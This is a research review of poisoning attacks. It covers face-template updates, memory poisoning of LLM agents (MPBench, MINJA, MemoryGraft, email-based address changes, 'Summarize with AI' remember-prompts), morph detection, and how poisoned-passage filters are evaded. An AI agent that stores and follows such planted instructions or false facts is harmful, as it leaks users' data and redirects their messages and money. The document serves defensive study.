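With a false-alarm rate of around 7%, a phone that updated once a day would reject about 25 genuine updates a year. Each rejection would barely affect the owner, because the phone would keep its existing template. The test also probably overstates the problem, because it groups together pictures that share a beard or a pair of glasses.

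More seriously, the detector can't work until it has two samples to compare. The 99% figure comes from systems that average their samples, where one injection almost never succeeds. On a system that looks for the nearest sample, 40% of FaceNet attacks succeeded after one injection. The test sequences also contained only poisoned samples. The detector as described compares consecutive samples, so if the owner logged in between two injections, it would compare each poisoned sample with a genuine one.

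### Four routes into an agent's memory

A face system accepts an update only if the new sample resembles the old ones. Agent memory generally has no such rule, and Dash and colleagues point out that usually nothing checks what an agent decides to save before it enters the store. They trace the problem to the language model, which reads the user's request, a web page and an email as one continuous text and can't reliably tell instructions from material it was only supposed to read.

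Their four write channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines the stored text. The simplest is an explicit instruction. For example, a web page might include an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. The agent stores this as the user's preference, and later sessions skip the check. In a delayed version, the instruction is to save the text when the user next says something like "yes", which most users soon do.

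If an agent has a standing retention policy, the attacker needs only text that seems worth saving, not an instruction. One of Dash and colleagues' examples is a network guide that presents re-entering your password at a certain helpdesk address as standard procedure. Another variant is an invented record of a past task, with an approach and a successful outcome, which the agent saves with its own experiences and later copies.

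Dash and colleagues use the term "compaction" for summarising long sessions. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places, perhaps in different words, so that the summariser treats it as important. The attacker can also control when compaction happens by padding their text until the session reaches the limit.

When an agent turns a finished task into a procedure, the procedure includes any harmful step from the task. Some agents then refine their procedures with use and treat every run that finishes without an error as proof that the steps are sound. This channel is the closest of the four to template self-update, because each use further entrenches the bad step.

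### How often the attacks work

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases in seven areas of work, such as email, calendars and web browsing. Each case has two stages. First, the agent carries out an ordinary task on material that contains the attack, and a separate language model checks whether the false instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is now in the agent's memory. If it is, a new session begins with a related request, and the separate model checks whether the agent's response follows the planted instruction.

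The tests used two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same underlying model, GPT-OSS-120B. The "both" columns below multiply the success rates of the two stages to estimate how often an attack works from start to finish.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | then followed | both | HERMES: stored | then followed | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
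| Command that waits for a "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invented past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

HERMES is about eight times easier to poison from start to finish than OpenClaw, although both agents run on the same model. Part of the difference is that HERMES has a looser retention policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker can reach with a page of text. The difference in what they save is clearest for the plausible false fact, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and HERMES 65%.

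The other part is how stored memories reach the model. At the start of every session, HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, so a planted entry is always in view. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to, so a planted entry has to come up in that search, much as a poisoned passage has to outrank others in a document store. Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make an agent good at long tasks also make it easy to poison.

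The percentages may not carry over to other agents. They come from a single model, and in many cases the researchers pasted the attack text next to the user's request, so the agent never had to fetch it, and labelled it as untrusted data. A real agent without that label might do worse. Existing filters for malicious instructions caught only some of these attacks and were worst at catching those that contain no instruction.

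### An attacker who only asks questions

Earlier research on agent memory often studied powerful attackers. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, works only if the attacker can write directly to the memory store and the victim later types a particular trigger phrase. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that drops both requirements and needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory.

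One of the test agents answers questions about hospital records. The attacker wants any question about patient A to return patient B's data. They begin with a normal question about A and add a note saying that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should look there. The agent follows the note in its reasoning, returns B's data and stores the exchange as an example. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note, which is enough because the agent retrieves its earlier example and follows it. After a few rounds, the attacker can leave out the note. The agent's memory then contains an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.

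This attack works much like the one with the glasses. In both, the first input needs a lot of help to get accepted, each accepted input makes the next one easier to get accepted, and the attacker gradually removes the help.

Across three types of agent, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led the agent to the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for a shopping agent.

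In these tests the memory started out empty or with four records, and the attack queries then arrived mixed in with a larger number of legitimate ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a hospital agent whose memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. They used two small models:

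| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records, more attack queries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Just six records were enough to stop nearly all the attacks, as long as the agent retrieved only three at a time. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison.

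Dong and colleagues' own figures are a reason not to take that for granted. When they raised the number of legitimate queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on a second one and for the shopping agent. The results probably differ between the two studies because the studies added different kinds of record. None of Dong and colleagues' legitimate queries mentioned the victim, while two of Sunil and colleagues' six did. A genuine record protects a question only if it competes with the false one to be retrieved for that question, just as good documents push a false passage out of search results only when they cover the same subject. On the dataset where success fell, questions about different patients were short and worded almost alike, so even records about other people could compete.

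On this reading, a large memory is safe on subjects that come up often and vulnerable on those that rarely do, such as a new patient. The evidence is still thin, because Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their agent found records by counting how many characters differ between two questions, a cruder method than embeddings. The result in their last row is also less surprising than it looks, because an agent that retrieves ten records is reading more or less everything in a memory of six legitimate records and four attack queries.

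### One document or one email

Other attacks need no conversation. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) hides its attack in a documentation file of the kind that a programming agent reads before it starts work. The file contains code that, when the agent runs it, builds a memory store of 110 past "successes". Of these, 100 are sound and ten recommend shortcuts, such as filling in all missing values with zero and marking the data as checked.

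The researchers then gave the agent 12 everyday data-analysis requests. The ten bad records made up 9% of the store but accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals, or 48%. This doesn't show how often the agent went on to take the shortcut. The attack also assumes an agent that will run code from a stranger's file, and an attacker who finds such an agent has simpler ways to do harm. Srivastava and He suggest that agents cryptographically sign the experiences they record themselves.

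*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) shows that an attacker can poison an office assistant's memory just by sending an email. The assistant watches the user's inbox and remembers what comes in. The attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves this, and when the user later asks it to send that colleague a document, it sends the document to the attacker. Across five kinds of agent and four models, about 98% of such messages were stored in memory and about 60% later took effect.

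Some newer memory systems select and rewrite what they store instead of keeping it word for word. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that this defeats earlier attacks, but that their own attack still succeeded up to 95% of the time.

### What companies have already tried

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. Some companies had added a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

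Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Several prompts came from health and finance sites, and one from a security vendor. Many of the companies had probably not written the prompts from scratch, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The prompt engineer behind CiteMET, one of the tools Microsoft names, said that "remember" was never meant to be coercive, according to de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud contracts*.

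Microsoft counted attempts, but its researchers also showed, using an invented website, that clicking such a button could add the site to an assistant's saved memories. They say that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked on Microsoft's own Copilot. The harms in the report, such as a finance chief signing a contract based on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

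These buttons use the simplest write channel, an explicit instruction. In MPBench, Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker can't speak as the user, but here the instruction arrives in the user's own input box after the user clicks. An agent that trusted only its user would still store it, and a record of the entry's origin might well list the user as its source.

Security researchers have also reported weaknesses directly to vendors. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) credited Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with cases that led it to change how Copilot handles memory. Microsoft's example, also hypothetical, resembles the command that waits for a "yes". A shared document contains hidden instructions, and nothing happens when the assistant reads it. Days later an unrelated message from the user triggers them, the assistant changes its memory, and from then on the attacker receives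 updates to the user's schedule. By then the user has little reason to connect the change to the document. Dash and colleagues cite similar reports about Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

### Would the drift detector work on memories?

All the samples in a face template show one person, so the detector can compare new samples with the template's centre. The system also rejects samples too far from that centre, so an attacker has to shift the template in small steps, which the detector relies on too. Agent memory has no such centre, because it holds notes on suppliers, travel plans and programming habits, which have no meaningful average. It also has no rule limiting how far a new entry can be from the old ones, so an attacker can write the final version straight away.

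Retrieval makes poisoning even harder to detect. An agent searches its memory for the entries nearest to the question, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that systems which look for the nearest sample were the easiest to poison with one injection. A detector that needs a second update would miss a single injection such as the email about a colleague's new address.

Another difference is that face recognition systems use distance in embedding space to decide who gets in, while for text that distance mostly reflects the topic. Two notes that give different account numbers for the same supplier will have nearly identical embeddings, even if one of the accounts belongs to a thief. Dong and colleagues found that poisoned and genuine records were thoroughly mixed in embedding space, and concluded that filtering by similarity would fail.

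The idea looks more promising for attacks that do need several steps. MINJA leaves a series of records about one patient, each pointing to the same other patient. Repeating a claim before compaction leaves several versions of it. A monitor could look for a burst of new entries that support the same conclusion about one subject, though none of these studies tested one. It would have a version of the sunglasses problem, because a user who starts a new project or changes jobs also produces a burst of similar entries.

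For single entries, Windows Hello may be a better model. It asks users to prove who they are before it changes the template, whether or not the update looks suspicious. An agent could likewise ask the user before it saves anything that changes where money or messages go. The rule would have to be narrow, because people asked about every memory would soon get annoyed and click "yes" without reading.

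Damage to an agent's memory is also harder to undo. When the face detector raises an alarm, the system deletes the suspect samples and restores the earlier template. An agent may already have worked a false entry into a summary or a procedure, and deleting the original would leave those in place. Copilot now records memory changes in an organisation's audit logs. Microsoft says this is meant to let investigators trace a memory from the document that prompted it to the conversations it influenced.

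## How often is a morph caught from the photograph alone?

When someone applies for a first passport, the office may have no earlier picture of them to compare with the photo they submit, so any check has to detect the fraud from that photo alone. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of morphs made with software included in their training, while falsely flagging one in a hundred genuine photos. When the software is unfamiliar, the share they catch can fall well below 40%.

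### What a detector looks for

Besides flaws around the eyes and lips, blending can leave a faint second hairline on the forehead, or skin that is smoother than a camera would record. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) groups detectors by the traces they use:

- Texture detectors measure fine patterns in the skin and hair.
- Image-quality detectors look for damage from editing and re-saving. One of them uses the numbers in which a JPEG file stores a picture. In an ordinary photo the leading digits of these numbers follow a predictable pattern, which morphing can disturb.
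- Noise detectors smooth the picture, subtract the result from the original and examine what is left.
- Deep-learning detectors have no fixed list of traces. Developers show a neural network many genuine photos and many morphs, and it finds differences between them.

Hybrid detectors combine several of these. But a single photo contains no independent information about what the applicant looks like, so all these detectors have to infer fraud from signs of how the picture was made.

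### How NIST tests detectors

Since June 2018, developers have been able to submit detectors to the NIST test now called FATE MORPH. NIST runs the software on its own computers, on photos it mostly keeps hidden from developers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) describes three tiers of morphs. The lowest tier has 1,183 crude morphs from a public website. The middle tier has tens of thousands made automatically with researchers' software. The top tier has a few hundred, mostly retouched by hand with commercial tools until few visible flaws remained.

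To compare detectors, NIST sets their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, then counts the morphs each one misses. The 2020 edition fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%, using about a million police mugshots as the genuine photos. The current leaderboard, last updated in January 2026, fixes it at 0.3%. The same detector will miss at least as many morphs at 0.3% as at 1%, so old and new results aren't directly comparable.

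In NIST's 2020 results, detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate. They did much better at a 10% rate. On one set of automated morphs, the best detector missed 89% at the 1% rate and 37% at the 10% rate. But a 10% rate would mean investigating a tenth of honest applicants, which few passport offices could do.

The detectors did no better on the crude website morphs, even though a person could see the flaws. All eight detectors with a result at the 1% setting missed at least 99% of these morphs.

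The University of Bologna's detector stood out by missing only 5% of the morphs in one set, which NIST had made with a method and tool from the same university. The detector missed nearly all the morphs in the website set and in one of the other automated sets at the same false-alarm rate. Ngan and colleagues concluded that developers can train or design a detector to recognise one morphing process, and that tests therefore need morphs from other sources.

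### Familiar and unfamiliar software

The Bologna result makes sense given how detectors are trained. A neural network adjusts until it can separate labelled morphs from genuine photos, and this process doesn't favour features that all morphs share over features found only in the training set. If every training morph comes from one program, the most useful feature may be the way that program smooths skin or fills in hair. The detector can then accept morphs from a program that does this differently.

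A detector's error rate can vary greatly between types of morph. *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer* (2025) reports equal error rates for several earlier detectors. Three of them had rates between 0.2% and 0.4% on one type of digital landmark morph, but between 43% and 46% on another type. Random guessing would give 50%.

Colbois and colleagues found that detectors tuned to one type of morph (landmark, GAN or diffusion) transfer poorly to the others, according to the survey *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026).

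An obvious remedy is to train detectors on more kinds of morph. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a detector built from a face recognition network and trained on varied morphs and camera conditions. Its equal error rate averages 3.58% across six generation methods, so poor results on some types aren't inevitable. But that average is a poor guide to how well the detector would handle a new method. In May 2026 Mei Ngan still listed new types of morph as a challenge for single-image detectors, according to Biometric Update. NIST keeps adding new types to its test, most recently two diffusion methods.

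Marija Ivanovska and her colleagues at the University of Ljubljana tried to avoid the problem with a detector called SelfMAD. They train it to find simulated versions of the kinds of flaws that morphing leaves behind, without using any actual morphs, so it has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one morphing program. According to Biometric Update, Ivanovska told a workshop in May 2026 that this made the detector better at handling unfamiliar and high-quality morphs.

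*SRL-MAD* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from genuine photos and treats images that differ from them as suspicious. It beat several detectors trained on real morphs. The paper also compares it with SelfMAD++, the newer version of Ivanovska's detector, and attributes the low error rates of SelfMAD++ to the clues that simulated flaws give about attacks. Those clues are a guess about what future morphs will look like, so a generator that left none of the simulated flaws could defeat SelfMAD++ too.

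### What happens when the photo has been on paper

Some passport offices accept paper photos, which their staff then scan. Detectors trained on digital files may not have been trained on any pictures with ink dots and scanner noise.

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, measured the effect on a standard test set of 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs. They printed every picture on glossy photo paper and scanned it on an office machine at 300 and 600 dots per inch (dpi). The morphs came from three landmark tools, two GANs and one diffusion method, MorDIFF. Eight detectors trained only on digital pictures then scored the original files and the scans. The table gives their equal error rates for the original files and the 600-dpi scans.

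| Detector | All morphs, digital | All morphs, scanned | Diffusion morphs, digital | Diffusion morphs, scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| FD-MAD | 5.1% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.7% | 32.8% | 10.8% | 89.5% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.7% | 31.3% | 5.3% | 48.6% |
| MADation (smaller model) | 11.9% | 53.6% | 1.1% | 59.0% |
| MADation (larger model) | 12.0% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 31.3% |
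| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.8% | 36.8% | 8.5% | 85.0% |
| PCA-MAD | 26.8% | 60.0% | 0.1% | 71.5% |
| Average | 11.0% | 41.9% | 5.8% | 60.7% |

Every detector got worse, and some did worse than guessing. An equal error rate above 50% means that the detector tends to score genuine photos as more likely to be morphs than the morphs themselves. FD-MAD had an equal error rate of 100% on scanned diffusion morphs, which means it scored every scanned genuine photo as more likely to be a morph than any of the scanned diffusion morphs.

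The same three researchers published FD-MAD earlier in 2026 (*FD-MAD*), so they are very unlikely to have chosen it to make a competing method look bad. It relies on traces of morphing in the finest detail of a picture, which printing covers with a dot pattern.

Scanning at a higher resolution doesn't help. The average was 41.7% at 300 dots per inch, almost the same as at 600, and a second scanner gave 39% to 40%. But the study used only one printer, and other printers or types of paper might do less damage. *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection* also lists one detector whose equal error rate rose only from 0.2% on digital landmark morphs to 1.4% after printing and scanning.

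The scanned morphs remained just as useful to a fraudster. At a threshold that lets through one stranger in a thousand, the face matcher ArcFace matched 71% of one GAN's digital morphs to both people blended in them, and 89% of the scanned versions. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing removes the fine traces of blending that the detector uses but keeps the broad shape of the face, which is enough for the matcher.

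### Missed morphs or false alarms?

Printing a photo can make a detector miss morphs or flag genuine photos, depending on how it changes the scores. Suppose a detector gives genuine digital photos a score of about 20 and morphs about 80, and flags anything above 50.

If ink dots resemble blending traces, they might add 40 points to every score, so genuine photos would score 60 and the detector would flag them all. If scanning blurs the traces instead, it might take 40 points off every score, so morphs would score 40 and pass. In both cases the office could fix this by setting a separate threshold for scanned photos.

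But if printing moves both groups' scores to around 50, the detector will make both kinds of error, and no threshold will separate the groups. Equal error rates show this problem because they don't depend on the threshold an office has chosen. The average of 42% means that most of the detectors Paulo and colleagues tested would need retraining, not just a new threshold.

In 2020, NIST tested detectors on a small set of 61 printed and scanned morphs. Most detectors missed few of them, but only because they flagged nearly every scanned photo, genuine or not. The Bologna detector erred the other way. It had caught most of the same morphs as digital files, but its miss rate rose by 49% (presumably percentage points) after they were printed and scanned. An office therefore can't assume that a detector that works poorly on scanned photos will flag too many and send them to a human examiner.

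Changes in image size can also change the error rates at a given threshold. Ngan and colleagues found that at a fixed threshold, sharper pictures produced fewer false alarms but more misses. An office that set its threshold on small photos and later asked applicants for larger ones could miss more morphs, even with the same software.

### Are diffusion morphs the hardest to catch?

Kiran Raja told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect and that developers should include them in training data. In the table's digital results, however, the average equal error rate on MorDIFF morphs was 5.8%, about half the average for all six types, and two detectors made no errors on them. After printing and scanning, MorDIFF became the hardest of the six types to detect. Part of the disagreement may be because MorDIFF dates from 2023 and Raja may have had newer methods in mind.

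SelfMAD++ detected these morphs well even after they were printed and scanned, with an equal error rate of 1%. It did worst on WebMorph, one of the older landmark tools, where its equal error rate rose from 6% on digital files to 26% on scans. A generator's age is therefore not a reliable measure of how dangerous its morphs are.

The test set has only 204 genuine photos, so a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.5%. The set therefore can't measure performance at the 0.3% false alarm rate that NIST uses. Even for the best detectors in the table, a passport office would need a test on far more genuine photos to know how many morphs they would miss at that rate.

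### Can people do better?

The result for untrained observers that David Robertson presented in May 2026 comes from *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017). In that study, 28 people, most of them young women at the University of York, acted as passport officers. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, one of a traveller and one in a passport frame, and decided whether both showed the same person. They were not told about morphs. They accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs, compared with 91% of genuine photos and 8% of photos of someone else.

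This was easier in one respect than judging a photo alone, because participants had a second picture to compare. But they were looking for a mismatch, not for signs of editing.

Robertson and colleagues then told another 42 people about morphs, showed them examples and advised them to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. This group could also answer "morph", and accepted only 21% of the equal blends. Robertson's account at the 2026 workshop was much less hopeful. Making people aware of morphs improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update.

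The quality of the morphs probably explains much of the difference. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, asked 80 people to pick out the morphs from sets of ten pictures, without comparison photos. At first they found about 48% of the morphs. After basic guidance they found 71%, or 79% if they had also practised on 20 pairs with feedback. They also mistook fewer genuine photos for morphs. But the researchers had not retouched these morphs, so the ghostly outlines were still visible.

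In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) repeated the 2018 experiment with morphs cleaned up in Photoshop. They rewrote the advice on spotting morphs to suit the remaining flaws, such as overly smooth skin, but neither advice nor practice improved the results. During practice, people correctly picked the morph from two pictures 51% of the time, compared with 89% in the 2018 study.

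Another experiment was closer to a border check. Student volunteers approached 1,410 people on a university campus, held up a small printed photo and asked whether it showed the volunteer. People said yes to 49% of the morphs, compared with 83% of the genuine photos. When the volunteer asked if they would reject the photo for any reason, only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer editing. After reading a sheet of advice, people identified 64% of the morphs, but they also mistook 36% of the volunteers' genuine photos for morphs.

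A simple computer model outperformed the people in the on-screen tests. But Kramer and colleagues had trained it on morphs they made the same way as the test morphs, an advantage the Bologna detector also had in NIST's test.

Professionals do little better than students. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested 410 people, mainly government employees who check identities for a living. Each judged 180 single photos. Their accuracy, averaged over morphs and genuine photos, was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Face comparison specialists reached 65% and border guards 55%.

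People with more training in examining faces didn't consistently score higher. Those with six to twelve months scored 63%, but those with more than five years scored 57%, slightly below people with none. Godage and colleagues knew of no full training programme for spotting morphs, so these people's training had mostly covered other tasks.

Printing and scanning made almost no difference to how well people did, with scores of 59.2% on digital photos and 58.8% on scans. This is less of an advantage over software than it sounds, because people already miss most of the fine traces that printing removes.

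Some people are much better than average at spotting morphs. In the 2017 study, individual briefed participants identified anywhere from 14% to 100% of the equal blends. Robertson now recommends choosing border staff for their natural ability with unfamiliar faces. That may help at a gate, where the officer can see the traveller. It is less certain to help with a single photo, because some participants who were excellent at comparing ordinary faces were very poor at spotting morphs.

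### A false photo with nothing to detect

Passport fraud doesn't require a morph. Robertson and colleagues describe an older method in which the accomplice renews a passport with an unedited photo of someone who looks like them. Such a photo has no second hairline or strange noise, so even a perfect morph detector would accept it, although it shows the wrong person.

A detector may flag an honest applicant's paper photo because of traces left by the printer. The detector could be right about those traces and the office would still make the wrong decision. Screening for artefacts is better at detecting known ways of producing a picture than at detecting a false record. To find out whether the photo shows the applicant, the office needs to compare it with a picture of the applicant from a source it trusts.

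## Do detectors of poisoned documents and memories fail in the same way?

Single-image detectors often learn the quirks of one morphing program instead of features that all morphs share. Filters for poisoned text have a similar problem. In a widely used test set, each poisoned passage includes a sentence that copies the question the attacker wants the system to answer wrongly. When Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted that sentence from each passage in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, the miss rate of a published filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

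### What the filters measure

A content filter gives a suspicion score to each passage, or to a whole set of retrieved passages, before they reach the language model. Most filters use one or more of four signals.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

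If a language model assigns every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. The strings of gibberish that some attackers add to move a passage's embedding have a very high perplexity, but fluent false text doesn't. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter, which used the small model GPT-2, missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages in their main test.

Clustering filters look for groups of passages that are too similar to each other. GuardRAG (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. It treats groups as more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and close to the question, and discards the most suspicious group of three or more passages. In one test with five poisoned passages per question, this cut attack success from 77% to 6%. Attack success was 23%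 when the attacker knew how the filter worked and chose passages that were further apart.

Genuine passages that agree can also form a tight group. In a test with no attack, Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

Outlier filters flag passages whose similarity to the question is unusual. Suppose a system retrieves five passages with similarities of 0.90, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.57. The large gap after the first suggests that someone wrote that passage to match the question. If an attacker plants five such passages, the scores might be 0.90, 0.89, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and the gap disappears.

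Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using thresholds meant to flag 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question, two outlier filters each stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five poisoned passages, they stopped none of 96. On Natural Questions, they stopped about half of such answers with one poisoned passage and 1 of 92 with five.

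GuardRAG has the opposite weakness. It can miss one or two poisoned passages because they don't form a group large enough to discard. Running both kinds of filter might help, but neither paper tests the combination.

The fourth kind of filter, a language-model guard, is a second model that decides whether the text is malicious. How well it works depends heavily on how capable that model is. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, planted a memo, disguised as a compliance policy, that told an agent to forward all outgoing email to an external "audit monitor". A small classifier with a perfect score on its 12 held-out test examples let the memo through, as did a guard with 1.5 billion parameters. Three frontier models used as guards flagged it.

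A filter's placement also matters. Leong tested filters that checked only the user's request, and these could not catch the memo because it arrived later, through retrieval.

### A copy of the question

PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question at the start of every poisoned passage, which helps the retriever find the passage. A filter can then recognise these passages by the copied question, without checking their claims.

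Kumar and Sahaym compared filters on the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, then again after deleting only the copied question. The table includes a simple check they added for comparison, which looks for little more than the copied question.

| Filter | Missed, question included | False alarms | Missed, question deleted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for the copied question | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |
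| TrustRAG, first stage (clustering) | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 1.5% | 1.0% | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| RAGDefender (clustering) | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| RAGuard (perplexity and similarity) | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Duplicate check | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| DRS (unusual embeddings) | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

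Both of the simple check's error rates were lower than RAGuard's on the original passages. A good result on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a filter can recognise false information.

RAGuard's ranking of the passages also got worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.953 to 0.758. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, RAGuard would still have missed 80% of the edited passages.

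The two clustering filters performed better because they use a different by-product of the attack, the five similar passages that PoisonedRAG plants for each question. Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's own code on the five passages that the retriever Contriever ranked highest. All five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 questions. It removed 99% of the poisoned passages it received, but this is weak evidence that it could tell them from genuine ones.

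Deleting the question makes poisoned passages less likely to be retrieved. In Kumar and Sahaym's corpus of about 24,000 documents, 93% of the edited passages still reached the top ten for their target question. With Contriever, the average number of poisoned passages in the top five fell from 4.8 to 2.4. Printing and scanning a morph, by contrast, hides traces of blending with little or no loss in its ability to fool a matcher.

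The copied question is common in published research. Of the 21 evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed:

- Eight verifiably used poisoned passages that contained the target question.
- Five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. In one of them, every genuine passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999.
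- Two used poisoned passages built in other ways, without the question.
- Six did not publish enough detail to tell.

Twelve of the 21 papers report no false-alarm rate at the threshold they use, so readers can't know how many genuine documents each filter would block to achieve its results.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Suppose a filter gives four genuine passages scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and four poisoned ones 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. It flags anything above 0.5, so it makes no mistakes. An attacker then rewrites the poisoned passages, and their scores fall to 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The filter now misses all four, but its AUROC is still a perfect 1 because each poisoned passage still scores higher than every genuine one.

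A threshold of 0.25 would fix this if the operator knew that the scores had shifted, but the AUROC doesn't measure that shift. Blurred scans can cause the same problem for a morph detector by lowering all its scores.

Kumar and Sahaym found a similar but less clear-cut result with their own scorer, a neural network whose features include length and copied questions. On a set of medical questions, the poisoned passages were much shorter than the genuine documents, and the scorer caught them all. They then padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with words from genuine documents in random order. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the scorer missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold. It would have missed 32% at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms.

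The network had learned to classify short documents as poisoned and long ones as safe. When the researchers retrained it without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages, because those passages still contained the copied question. Once they removed both the length clue and the copied question, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 and no threshold could help.

Padding the passages with normal sentences had also made the perplexity filter miss many of them, and an earlier draft of the paper gave this as its main example of the threshold problem. But the filter missed none in the control, where the padding was the same length but its words were in random order. This showed that the filter had missed passages because the fluent sentences made them less surprising on average, not because they were longer, so Kumar and Sahaym withdrew the example.

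Kumar and Sahaym also propose describing a test set with two numbers before running any filter on it: the share of poisoned passages that contain the target question word for word, and the share whose length falls within the normal range for genuine documents (the 5th to 95th percentile). These numbers are useful as a warning, but they don't predict how well a particular filter will do. They were tested on only four corpora, with 40 questions in each, and gave the wrong indication for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter.

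The results also warrant caution because three of the four corpora contain poisoned text that the researchers generated from published templates, and most of the filters are their own re-implementations. The RAGuard result is among the stronger ones because it uses the original attackers' passages, but it too comes from a re-implementation. Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend their own scorer, because an attacker who tested edits against it got 97.7% of poisoned documents through.

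### Commands are easier to catch than facts

Many filters look for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the model was only supposed to read, but some attacks on agent memory contain no instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on attacks from MPBench and on 2,997 harmless examples, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning.

In the table, attacks with a visible signal contain commands or conspicuous repetition. The others use plausible false facts, invented past successes and poisoned procedures.

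| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Visible signal, caught | No visible signal, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1.0% | 84% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 2.7% | 74% | 42% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45.0% | 68% | 28% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 8.7% | 73% | 43% |
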